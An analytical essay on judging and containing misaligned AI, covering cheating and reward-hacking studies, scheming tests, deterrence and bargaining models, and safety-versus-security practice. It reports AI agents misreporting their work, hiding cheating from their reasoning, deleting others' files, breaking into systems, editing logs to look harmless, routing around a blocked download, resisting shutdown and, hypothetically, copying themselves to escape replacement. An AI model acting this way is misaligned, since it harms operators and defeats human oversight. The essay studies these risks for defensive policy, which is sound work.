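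Tests of cheating come closer to ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

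Gray Swan chose situations in which cheating was possible, so these rates don't describe everyday use. But their wide range suggests that the propensity depends heavily on how developers build and train a model. A model can also have this propensity without being hostile. The agent in the storage test gained nothing from the other team's loss, and, according to InternetUA, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a test.

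*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models, the kind of controlled study that Summerfield and colleagues had called for. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, on which 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. An analyst who assessed each agent alone would therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them might cheat.

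The evidence is more reassuring on deliberate sabotage of safeguards. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on Google's methods, describes tests of this kind, known as honeypots. Researchers give a model coding tasks in real software from their own safety research, where the work gives it a chance to tamper with a safeguard. A model that is only doing its job has no reason to do so. These tests are much less artificial than the blackmail story.

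A model that resists one temptation may still give in to another. The company Trajectory Labs gave agents running on the same Gemini model an impossible task and ordered them never to give up. The agents repeatedly tried to get into a real organisation's systems without permission, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026). Both results are consistent with a model that has no standing aim of escaping oversight but will override other people's rules when it is under enough pressure to finish. Developers have begun to argue about goals in similar terms, and one of the main claims in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* is that its model lacks "consistent dangerous goals". An analyst could accept such a claim and still refuse to give the model access to anything important, since a model with inconsistent goals can also do damage.

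### Why the usual evidence of intent is weak

Intelligence analysts judge a foreign government's intent from its public statements, military doctrine, past conduct and any secret plans they manage to obtain. Each has a rough counterpart for AI.

Statements are the weakest evidence of intent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Governments lie too, but a government that lies about its plans still has to tell its own officials the truth, and one of them may talk. In the early 1980s, the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky told Britain that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a Western first strike. A model has no staff who could contradict its statements, and its answer may change if the question is worded slightly differently.

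The instructions and principles that developers write for their models are the counterpart of doctrine. They describe what the developer wants. A misaligned model departs from them, so reading them more closely will not reveal the misalignment.

Past conduct is weaker evidence of intent because models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a variation on the blackmail experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

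Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous goal if a dangerous model can recognise the test. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous goal. A model without one always passes a certain test, and a model with one passes half the time. After a pass, the probability of a dangerous goal falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5 per cent. But if a dangerous model can usually recognise the test, and so passes 95 per cent of the time, the probability barely falls, to 0.095 ÷ 0.995, or about 9.5 per cent.

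The error can also go the other way. A reader's comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that models sometimes behave worse when they suspect a test, apparently because they think the testers want to see whether they can deceive. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

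A model's written reasoning is the closest equivalent to an intercepted plan, but it is incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave models exam questions along with hints to the answers. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

Developers can also make this source less reliable by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's account of a small training run, separate from its products, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. An analyst who relied on the reasoning would have thought that the model was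 improving.

### What access to a model's internals adds

Analysts can study an AI model in ways they could never study a foreign leader. They can copy it, return it to the moment before a decision, change one fact and run it again, repeating this thousands of times. The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues requires almost exactly this procedure. If analysts have the model's parameters, they can also change its internal activity as it works. Anthropic did this when it suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, whereas no interrogator can make a suspect less aware of being questioned.

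There is some evidence that access to a model's internals helps investigators find hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. But the training data also helped, so the success was not due to the internals alone, and the teams knew that there was something to find.

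Evidence from a model's internal activity also needs interpretation. Researchers may find a pattern that appears when a model lies and label it "deception", but the same pattern might appear when the model writes a detective story. If developers train the model until the pattern disappears, it may still lie without showing the pattern, as can happen when they train against signs of deception in its written reasoning.

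An intelligence agency will rarely have the parameters of a rival's best model, but it could have those of the models its own government uses. If suppliers cooperate, misalignment in those models may therefore be easier to investigate than a rival's hostile intent. An agency that rents a model as an online service usually can't examine its parameters, which makes misalignment harder to detect.

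## Whether a misaligned AI can be deterred

Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing whoever might commit it that it would fail or do them more harm than good. Nuclear powers have relied on it against each other since the early Cold War. Officials who come to see a misaligned AI system as a threat actor will probably ask whether they can deter it too. Whether they can depends partly on the system's goals and partly on what its operators can credibly threaten or promise.

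### What deterrence requires

The American economist Thomas Schelling treated deterrence as a form of bargaining. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he pointed out that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only if it implies a promise not to shoot anyone who stops, because a person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

For Schelling and later theorists, deterrence requires an identifiable actor that values something the deterrer can take away. The actor must notice the threat, believe it, weigh it against the possible gain, and expect to be spared if it complies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, adds that the deterrer needs clear red lines that it has communicated and can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out its threat.

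Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, such as threatening to bomb an attacker's cities, from deterrence by denial, such as fortifying a coast so heavily that an invasion looks hopeless.

Deterrence works when:

(chance of success × gain) − (chance of punishment × its cost) < value of holding back

These are all the actor's own estimates, so a threat it hasn't noticed has no effect. For example, a state might be considering seizing an island worth 100 to it. It estimates that an invasion has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and a 50 per cent chance of provoking retaliation by the island's ally, which would do the state 80 worth of harm. Leaving things as they are is worth 30 to it.

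| Situation | Value of invading | Value of holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 − 40 = 20 | 30 | Holds back |
| The state thinks the ally is probably bluffing, and puts retaliation at 20 per cent | 60 − 16 = 44 | 30 | Invades |
| It still thinks so, but mines on the beaches cut its chance of success to 30 per cent | 30 − 16 = 14 | 30 | Holds back |
| It believes the original threat, but expects the ally to attack it sooner or later anyway | 60 − 40 = 20 | 10 | Invades |

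In the last case the threat is as strong as in the first. It fails because the state no longer expects to be spared.

### What an AI system has to lose

Suppose an AI agent runs a military supply network, values only completed deliveries, and learns that its operators will replace it next week. It could try to copy itself to outside computers and keep control of the network from there. It gives this a 10 per cent chance of success, which would allow 1,000 more deliveries, so the attempt has an expected value of 100 deliveries. The operators threaten to delete it if they catch it, but this does not deter it, because replacement will end its deliveries anyway. Even with a 1 per cent chance of success, it would expect more deliveries from trying to escape than from holding back.

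*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) traces the difficulty of deterring a misaligned AI to the law, which treats AI systems as property. A company will usually want to switch off or retrain a misaligned system because a better-aligned replacement is worth more. If the system expects this, the threat of further penalties adds no deterrence. Economists similarly argue that a criminal who already faces the death penalty for one crime loses little by committing another.

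The operators could instead promise to let the agent complete another 150 deliveries if it behaves. Behaving would then be worth more to the agent than trying to escape, but only if it believed the promise. It might not, because companies retire models for commercial reasons, governments change the law, and an AI system cannot sue anyone who breaks a promise to it. Developers also test models with invented scenarios, so a model that has learned to recognise tests has some reason to doubt real promises and threats.

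Copying weakens the threat of deletion further. If operators have a 90 per cent chance of finding any one copy, and the chances are independent, they have a 59 per cent chance of finding all the copies when there are five, but only a 12 per cent chance when there are twenty. How much copying weakens the threat depends on the system's goal. One surviving copy may be enough if the goal is for the deliveries to continue, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, deletion would still defeat that copy's goal.

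Today's agents may not weigh punishment at all. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 18 AI incidents, most of them disclosed in 2026, with theories of crime and finds nothing in the record that corresponds to an offender anticipating a sanction. The developers, their partners and the victims bore the consequences, rather than the agents. An agent set up for a single task normally stops running when the task ends, whether or not it has behaved, so the threat of shutdown gives it little reason to behave.

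However, this evidence is biased, because an agent that held back for fear of punishment would not appear in a collection of incidents.

### The argument from Los Alamos

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, discusses the possibility that an AI system could be impossible to deter. It warns that a powerful AI system outside human control could be a new kind of threat actor, and that defence planners, who think about states and human groups, have no clear strategy for deterring it.

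Some researchers argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. If it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might stop working against it. These researchers acknowledge that such a system may be unlikely in the near term.

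The system is described as "self-preserving", and an actor that wants to survive has something to lose, which deterrence requires. The claim that a misaligned AI has nothing to lose is therefore unconvincing. The claim that its enemies might not be able to reach it is convincing. Los Alamos would face a similar problem with a terrorist group whose members it could not find, although an AI could also copy itself in seconds.

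Generous and colleagues recommend preparations that do not depend on deterring the AI. They want researchers to study rogue AI on a computer isolated from all networks, and the government to form dedicated teams and put resources in place before an emergency. They also want more secrecy, because developers now train models on public descriptions of how defenders detect malicious behaviour. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans.

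### Built-in penalties and locked doors

Some legal scholars are more hopeful about punishment. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, consider a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. There may be no one to blame, but they argue the agent can still be deterred because it treats sanctions as costs. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building a "deterrence formula" into AI agents beforehand and punishing people who fail to do so.

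Suppose an AI trading agent could earn $5 million by manipulating the market. If it expects a 20 per cent chance of a $30 million fine, the expected fine is $6 million and it should trade honestly. But if it can halve the chance of detection by hiding its trades, the expected fine falls to $3 million, and it should manipulate the market and hide the evidence. Fines also deter the agent only if its designer has succeeded in making it care about them, which may not be true of a misaligned agent.

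Offenders sometimes respond to a threat by changing how they offend, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. Drug dealers, for example, may do this when police start watching a street. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to how models hide their intentions when training penalises their written reasoning, though they don't claim that the two have the same cause.

Denial, which means blocking harmful actions rather than threatening to punish them, avoids much of the difficulty of deterring a misaligned AI because it can stop an agent that doesn't fear punishment. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer prevented the harm by refusing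 the code, although nothing had deterred the agent.

An agent that is blocked may also look for another way to get what it wants. In one case that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, a security service blocked an agent from downloading a file from an Australian government health agency. Within minutes the agent was probing the website for weaknesses, and it then downloaded the same file, which was public, from a server the agency used for testing.

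Operators can also make holding back more attractive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the discussion on their shared message board concerned those 198. An agent that is rewarded only for solutions gains nothing by admitting that it can't solve a task. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely. This raises the value of holding back in the inequality, although it works by training the agent's habits and the agent may not weigh consequences at all. If the reward is too large, agents may give up on tasks they could have solved.

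### Bargaining with an AI system

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems a larger stake in peace. They model humans and a misaligned AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the system down or retraining it. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
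| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This prisoner's dilemma assumes that striking first is an advantage and that the winner can take over the loser's resources.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. If humans exploited the AI but treated it well enough to give it 1,500 of their 5,000 payoff, it would prefer obeying to fighting for 1,000, and humans would prefer their remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if one-sided aggression yielded only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that took so much of their payoff.

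"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goal. In the paper's model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. Courts could then fine an AI for small offences, because it would have property to lose.

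The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, which is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 300, however long trade continues. In their model, trade can be worth more than attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. A discount that low is plausible if the two sides make thousands of deals a day, but less so if the AI expects its developer to replace it within months.

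Trade does not remove the danger of a war that starts from fear, either. They acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better if it attacks too.

They suggest that even an unreliable off switch would help. Suppose the switch works half the time, and the AI gets nothing when it does. Attacking peaceful humans would then be worth 2,500 to the AI, less than the 3,000 from leaving them alone. But if the AI expects humans to attack, fighting is still worth 500, compared with nothing for holding back. The switch therefore deters the AI only if the AI has reason to expect peace. Combined with trade, the switch would halve the number of exchanges needed to make peace the better choice.

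Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better than people at everything might hire them, much as a lawyer who is good at tax returns may still pay an accountant to free up time for more valuable work. This argument could hold if the AI is short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. But if it is short of energy, it may prefer to take the energy people need and let them starve.

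The most serious objection is that owning property would help a misaligned system become too powerful to need people. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and they reply that conflict is practically assured anyway if AI systems have no rights, but that claim depends on their model. They accept that people can switch off today's systems. An official who expects that to remain true has little reason to grant AI systems property rights.

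### Deterring the people who build it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, contains the best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, which is meant to deter governments. If one state tried to build an AI system far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would therefore have a motive to sabotage the project, at first by covert hacking and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to start.

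"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did, and is not calling for attacks. Although MAIM is named after a nuclear doctrine, it relies largely on denial, since the main threat is that rivals will stop the project from succeeding.

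MAIM avoids the problems of deterring an AI system by deterring governments, which are a more familiar target. A government has territory and an economy to lose, and employs people to study foreign threats. Misalignment gives rivals a reason to fear a project, but their threat does not change how an AI system behaves once it is built. The threat also covers only projects that alarm a foreign power. No rival would bomb a data centre because a ministry's supply agent had learned the wrong objective, and some rivals might welcome the fault.

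Other proposals have less to do with misalignment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance. Under this strategy, the United States would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that stole its models or attacked its AI infrastructure. The detailed policy would be mostly classified, and the public version would be deliberately vaguer. If the strategy succeeded, it would discourage the sabotage that MAIM depends on, including sabotage of an American project about to lose control of its system.

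Critics doubt that MAIM meets the ordinary conditions for deterrence. A red line might be training a model with a certain level of hacking skill, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether states could see a rival approaching such a line, and how quickly the rival could then cross it. Generous and colleagues add that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are. If a lead of a few months brought a huge military advantage, a government might strike early for fear of acting too late.

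Mistakes are another danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that in any deterrence system somebody may not get the message. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace while both governments were trying to avoid a war.

*Against racing to AGI* also considers whether MAIM could make misalignment worse. Governments competing under it would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals, and training for this might encourage the systems to seek power. But governments would probably train such systems anyway, so the additional risk is unclear. Deterrence could also help by delaying the most advanced systems, which would leave more time to solve the technical problems. However, MAIM gives governments little reason to spend that time on alignment unless their rivals require evidence of safety before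 leaving a project alone.

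## How nuclear, biological and engineering practice separates safety from security

The people who run nuclear power stations, disease laboratories and chemical plants have long divided protection into safety, which deals with unintended harm such as accidents, and security, which deals with deliberate harm such as attacks. A misaligned AI system is hard to place in this scheme because it may do harm without malice and still find ways around the safeguards.

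### The accident and the attacker

*The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), an International Atomic Energy Agency report by the agency's nuclear safety advisers, distinguishes safety from security by how an event begins. Safety events begin with natural occurrences, equipment failures or human mistakes, while security events begin with malicious acts by people who intend to get around the plant's protections.

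The IAEA accepts in its 2022 glossary that there is no exact distinction between safety and security. Safety covers harm from radiation "whatever the cause", which would include the results of sabotage, while security covers only intentional acts by people. The glossary defines a threat as a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act. An AI system that damaged a reactor while pursuing a mistaken goal would therefore be a safety problem but not a threat, though it would also be a threat under the broader DHS definition.

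Designers of a nuclear plant work from a design-basis accident, which the plant must withstand, and a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers it must defeat. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by the agency's safety and security advisers, explains who sets each one.

| | Design-basis accident | Design-basis threat |
|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | A fault, such as a loss of cooling water, and the limits on any release of radiation | The attackers' numbers, weapons, explosives, information and inside help |
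| Who sets it | The operator, with review by the regulator | The government, which has the intelligence |
| What the operator must show | Even on cautious assumptions, the radiation stays within acceptable limits | The plant's protection can defeat these attackers |
| What happens beyond it | Designers consider some worse accidents, and outside emergency services may have to help | The state sends additional forces |

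A government can write a design-basis threat without estimating how likely an attack is, but it still has to decide how strong an attack the operator should pay to resist. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, by the Harvard nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn (2004), calls this choice inevitably political. In April 2003, American regulators strengthened the design-basis threat for nuclear power plants in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The details are classified, but Bunn cites reports that the new threat still assumed a far smaller group of attackers than the four teams of four or five men who carried out those attacks.

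### Laboratories and factories

The World Health Organization makes a similar distinction for laboratories. Its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) defines biosafety as preventing unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Its separate guidance on laboratory biosecurity, updated in 2024, covers theft, misuse and deliberate release. A ventilated cabinet that stops a researcher from inhaling anthrax is a biosafety measure, and a lock on the freezer is a biosecurity measure. The cabinet does not stop a researcher from stealing anthrax. The FBI concluded that a scientist with authorised access at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

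Engineers use separate international standards to grade safety and security. IEC 61508, the general standard for automatic safety equipment, grades a safety function by how often it fails. At the third of its four levels, a rarely needed emergency shut-off must fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. IEC 62443, the standard for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it can resist. Its second level is for attackers with simple methods, few resources and low motivation, and its fourth is for highly motivated attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources.

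Nobody can convert one scale into the other. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software, known as Triton, that could have stopped the controllers from preventing an explosion. This type of controller was certified to the third safety level. The certificate was good evidence about random faults, but it did not show whether an intruder could reprogram the controllers. Under IEC 61508, engineers should analyse security threats if they can reasonably foresee malicious action, so the two standards are meant to work together.

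### When safety and security conflict

Many measures serve both safety and security. The thick containment building around a reactor holds in radiation and also keeps out attackers. Plants have spare sets of safety equipment in case one breaks down, so a saboteur has to disable several. According to the IAEA advisers, designs that tolerate human error also give some protection against disloyal employees, and precautions against disloyal employees also reduce errors.

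In other cases, safety and security conflict. A door should open easily in a fire but stay shut to intruders, and the designer of an electric lock has to decide whether it opens or stays locked when the power fails. As a compromise, some American buildings have exits that sound an alarm and open 15 seconds after somebody pushes the bar, or at once if the fire alarm goes off. A thief who knows this can set off the fire alarm to get out without the delay.

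INSAG-24 gives examples from power stations. Barriers that delay attackers can also delay firefighters or trap staff. Guards' firing positions may put essential safety equipment in the line of fire. When electricians cut the power to an area for maintenance, they may also switch off its security cameras.

A standard biohazard sign on a laboratory door names the microbe inside, which helps a cleaner or firefighter but also shows a thief which room to break into. The US government's 2009 biosafety manual acknowledged this conflict and told institutions to balance the safety and security risks. One compromise is to post the danger level and an emergency phone number outside the room, and the microbe's name inside.

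The conflict over information is harder to settle. Safety improves when operators tell each other about their accidents, because other plants can then avoid the same mistakes. But security staff share information only with those who need it. A saboteur could use a detailed safety analysis as a plan of attack, because it identifies the combinations of failures that would release the most radiation.

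AI developers face a version of this problem because, as the Los Alamos researchers warned, later models may train on published accounts of how defenders catch bad behaviour. Secrecy would make it harder for other developers to check their own models and for outsiders to learn from accidents. But developers could publish what went wrong and share the details of their detection methods only with each other.

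An off switch raises the same issue as the fire door. If any employee can stop an AI agent that runs a supply network, a malfunction will do less damage, but an enemy who recruits or deceives one employee can halt the whole network. INSAG-24 recommends settling unavoidable conflicts by choosing whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. That is sensible, but someone must then compare the risk of an accident with the risk of an attack, which the two professions estimate differently.

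### Why more guards can mean less security

After September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In 2004 the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Engineers add spare pumps because one pump does not usually affect how well another works. Guards do affect each other, and Sagan gave three reasons why adding them might make a site less secure:

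- **Common-mode failure:** one fault can defeat several layers of protection at once. A guard who secretly works for the attackers can do this, and a larger force is more likely to include one.
- **Social shirking:** each guard may be less careful if others are watching too.
- **Overcompensation:** managers who feel safer may take more risks.

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each has a 60 per cent chance, so at least one stops the attack 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84 per cent of the time. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would cut everyone's chance by 15 per cent of its current value, which makes a great difference in larger forces.

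| Guards | Each guard's chance, Sagan's model | Whole force, Sagan's model | Whole force, Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's model, a third guard does slightly more harm than good, and a force of six is useless. In Bunn's version, the benefit levels off at about four guards and then declines slowly. Neither set of numbers comes from observation. Bunn pointed out that many facilities worldwide employ large guard forces, which suggests that their operators do not see effectiveness collapse at six guards.

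Bunn also gave reasons why guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight. A traitor also matters less in a large force. If three attackers face five guards and one of the five changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but a force of 20 could probably cope.

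Later evidence supports part of Sagan's argument. Using a computer simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) found that common-mode failure could make additional guards counterproductive, while shirking mainly made them inefficient. In a database cited by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards themselves were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

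Sagan's warning applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Copies of one monitor will tend to miss the same things, just as targeting models trained on the same photographs do. Human reviewers may also check less carefully if they expect the monitor to catch any problem. If the monitor can block or approve another agent's actions, it is also an insider with privileged access.

### Average losses and worst cases

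Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the difference in method mathematically. A safety engineer estimates how often each fault will occur and chooses the design with the lowest average loss. A security engineer assumes that an opponent will look for the weakest point, and chooses the design whose worst loss is smallest:

Safety: minimise the sum of (probability of each fault × loss from that fault)

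Security: minimise the largest loss that an attacker can cause

A fault that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker can trigger it, so the two methods can favour different designs. In an invented example, a chemical plant must choose between two valve controllers. Of every 100 valve faults, 99 are small leaks and one is a burst pipe.

| | Loss from a leak | Loss from a burst pipe | Average loss per fault |
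|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | $1 million | $50 million | $1.49 million |
| Controller B | $2 million | $10 million | $2.08 million |

The right controller depends on the danger an engineer is asked to consider. A safety engineer would choose controller A, which has the lower average loss. But an attacker who could cause either fault would choose to burst the pipe, so a security engineer would choose controller B.

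In practice, safety and security methods overlap. Nuclear engineers also plan for severe accidents without relying on their probability, and the 2023 IAEA report describes how probability methods are becoming useful in security. American plants test their guards in mock attacks with laser weapons, which produces some data. But the guards know the attack is a test, so even good results are uncertain evidence of how they would behave in a real one.

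Qi and colleagues found similar conflicts in AI. For example, training an image classifier on deliberately misleading pictures makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary ones. They also defend safeguards that determined attackers can defeat. Invisible watermarks on AI-generated images may help ordinary users recognise them, even though a skilled forger can remove the watermark. Such a measure has some value for safety and much less for security, and lawmakers who confuse the two will expect too much of it.

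### Treating both as problems of control

In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), William Young and Nancy Leveson, systems engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that accidents and successful attacks both happen because a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. They proposed that engineers start by deciding which losses are unacceptable, rather than by looking for causes. Engineers should then identify the commands that could lead to those losses and work out how to prevent them or make them harmless.

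A controller can create danger in four ways: it may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let one continue too long or stop too soon. Young and Leveson use the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. A mechanical limit on speed could have protected the centrifuges whether the dangerous command came from a hacker, a mistaken operator or a software fault.

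This suits misalignment well because engineers can begin without deciding whether an AI system has intent. For an agent that runs a fuel network, one dangerous command would be to open a valve while a crew is repairing the pipe. A physical lock that only the crew can open would keep the valve shut, whatever the agent's reason for giving the command.

The approach works less well when nobody can list the dangerous commands in advance. An agent that writes software or sends email can do harm in far more ways than a centrifuge controller can. Intent also matters again when engineers judge how well a control will hold, because a control that handles random errors adequately may not stop a system that looks for a way around it.

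### Where misalignment belongs

Qi and colleagues classify uncontrolled "rogue AIs" as a safety problem. They define safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. An agent that harms its own operators without any outsider's help is therefore a safety problem.

A misaligned model's behaviour fits the usual methods of safety analysis less well. Qi and colleagues explain that an accidental risk generally remains fairly stable once identified, so engineers can estimate it from a large enough sample. This isn't true of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2024, they described the danger of AI systems resisting shutdown or seeking power as speculative and futuristic. A year later, models sabotaged their own shutdown in experiments.

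Something can adapt to a defence without malice or intent, as bacteria do. If doctors treat tuberculosis with one drug, the few bacteria that happen to resist it survive and multiply. Doctors plan for this by prescribing several drugs together, because a bacterium that resists all of them is far rarer. An AI agent may be harder to contain because it can read about a safeguard and plan around it in a single task, whereas bacteria adapt through random mutation over many generations.

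Misalignment is therefore a safety problem by origin, but some of the analysis has to come from security. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the two in *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 solve programming problems and assumed that it might try to hide malicious code in its answers. The defenders could use GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, and a limited amount of human checking. A red team then looked for GPT-4's best strategy against each defence. The researchers made this assumption to find out which defences would hold in the worst case, and did not claim that GPT-4 was actually trying to sabotage the work.

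A full worst-case analysis may exaggerate the danger, because a misaligned agent usually has no reason to do as much damage as possible. It looks for gaps that help it reach its goal and ignores the rest. Suppose the chemical plant puts an AI agent in charge of its valves, and the agent's mistaken goal might lead it to burst the pipe. Controller B becomes the better choice once the chance of that exceeds about 1.5 per cent per fault.

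Agencies could also borrow the design-basis threat. For an AI agent, the specification might list its skills, its permissions, what it knows about the safeguards, and how many copies could work together. The operator would then have to show that the safeguards hold against such an agent, as a nuclear operator does for a team of attackers. This would turn the Pentagon's practice of planning against capability into a requirement that an inspector could check. Nuclear officials can base their specification on what terrorists have done, but there is much less experience of AI agents working against their operators. Developers would also have a financial reason to argue for a weaker hypothetical agent, just as plant owners have reason to prefer a smaller group of attackers.

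*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety and security as distinct disciplines but recommends managing them together, with mixed teams and monitoring for both dangerous malfunctions and signs of intrusion. Nuclear experience supports this. The 2023 IAEA report notes that nobody may know at first whether an event is an accident or an attack, and recommends that safety and security staff develop a shared culture. Some countries, including Britain and the United States, give both jobs to one nuclear regulator, while France and Australia divide them.

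When different departments handle safety and security, a danger can easily be left to neither. Qi and colleagues point out that American rules already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, yet regulators had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. They also describe an American research programme on safe AI that excluded work on defending systems against adversaries; a different agency funded that work. A researcher who wanted to study how a model evades its own safeguards might have had trouble deciding where to apply. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the new name does not determine which team handles a system that works around its controls without anyone having attacked it.

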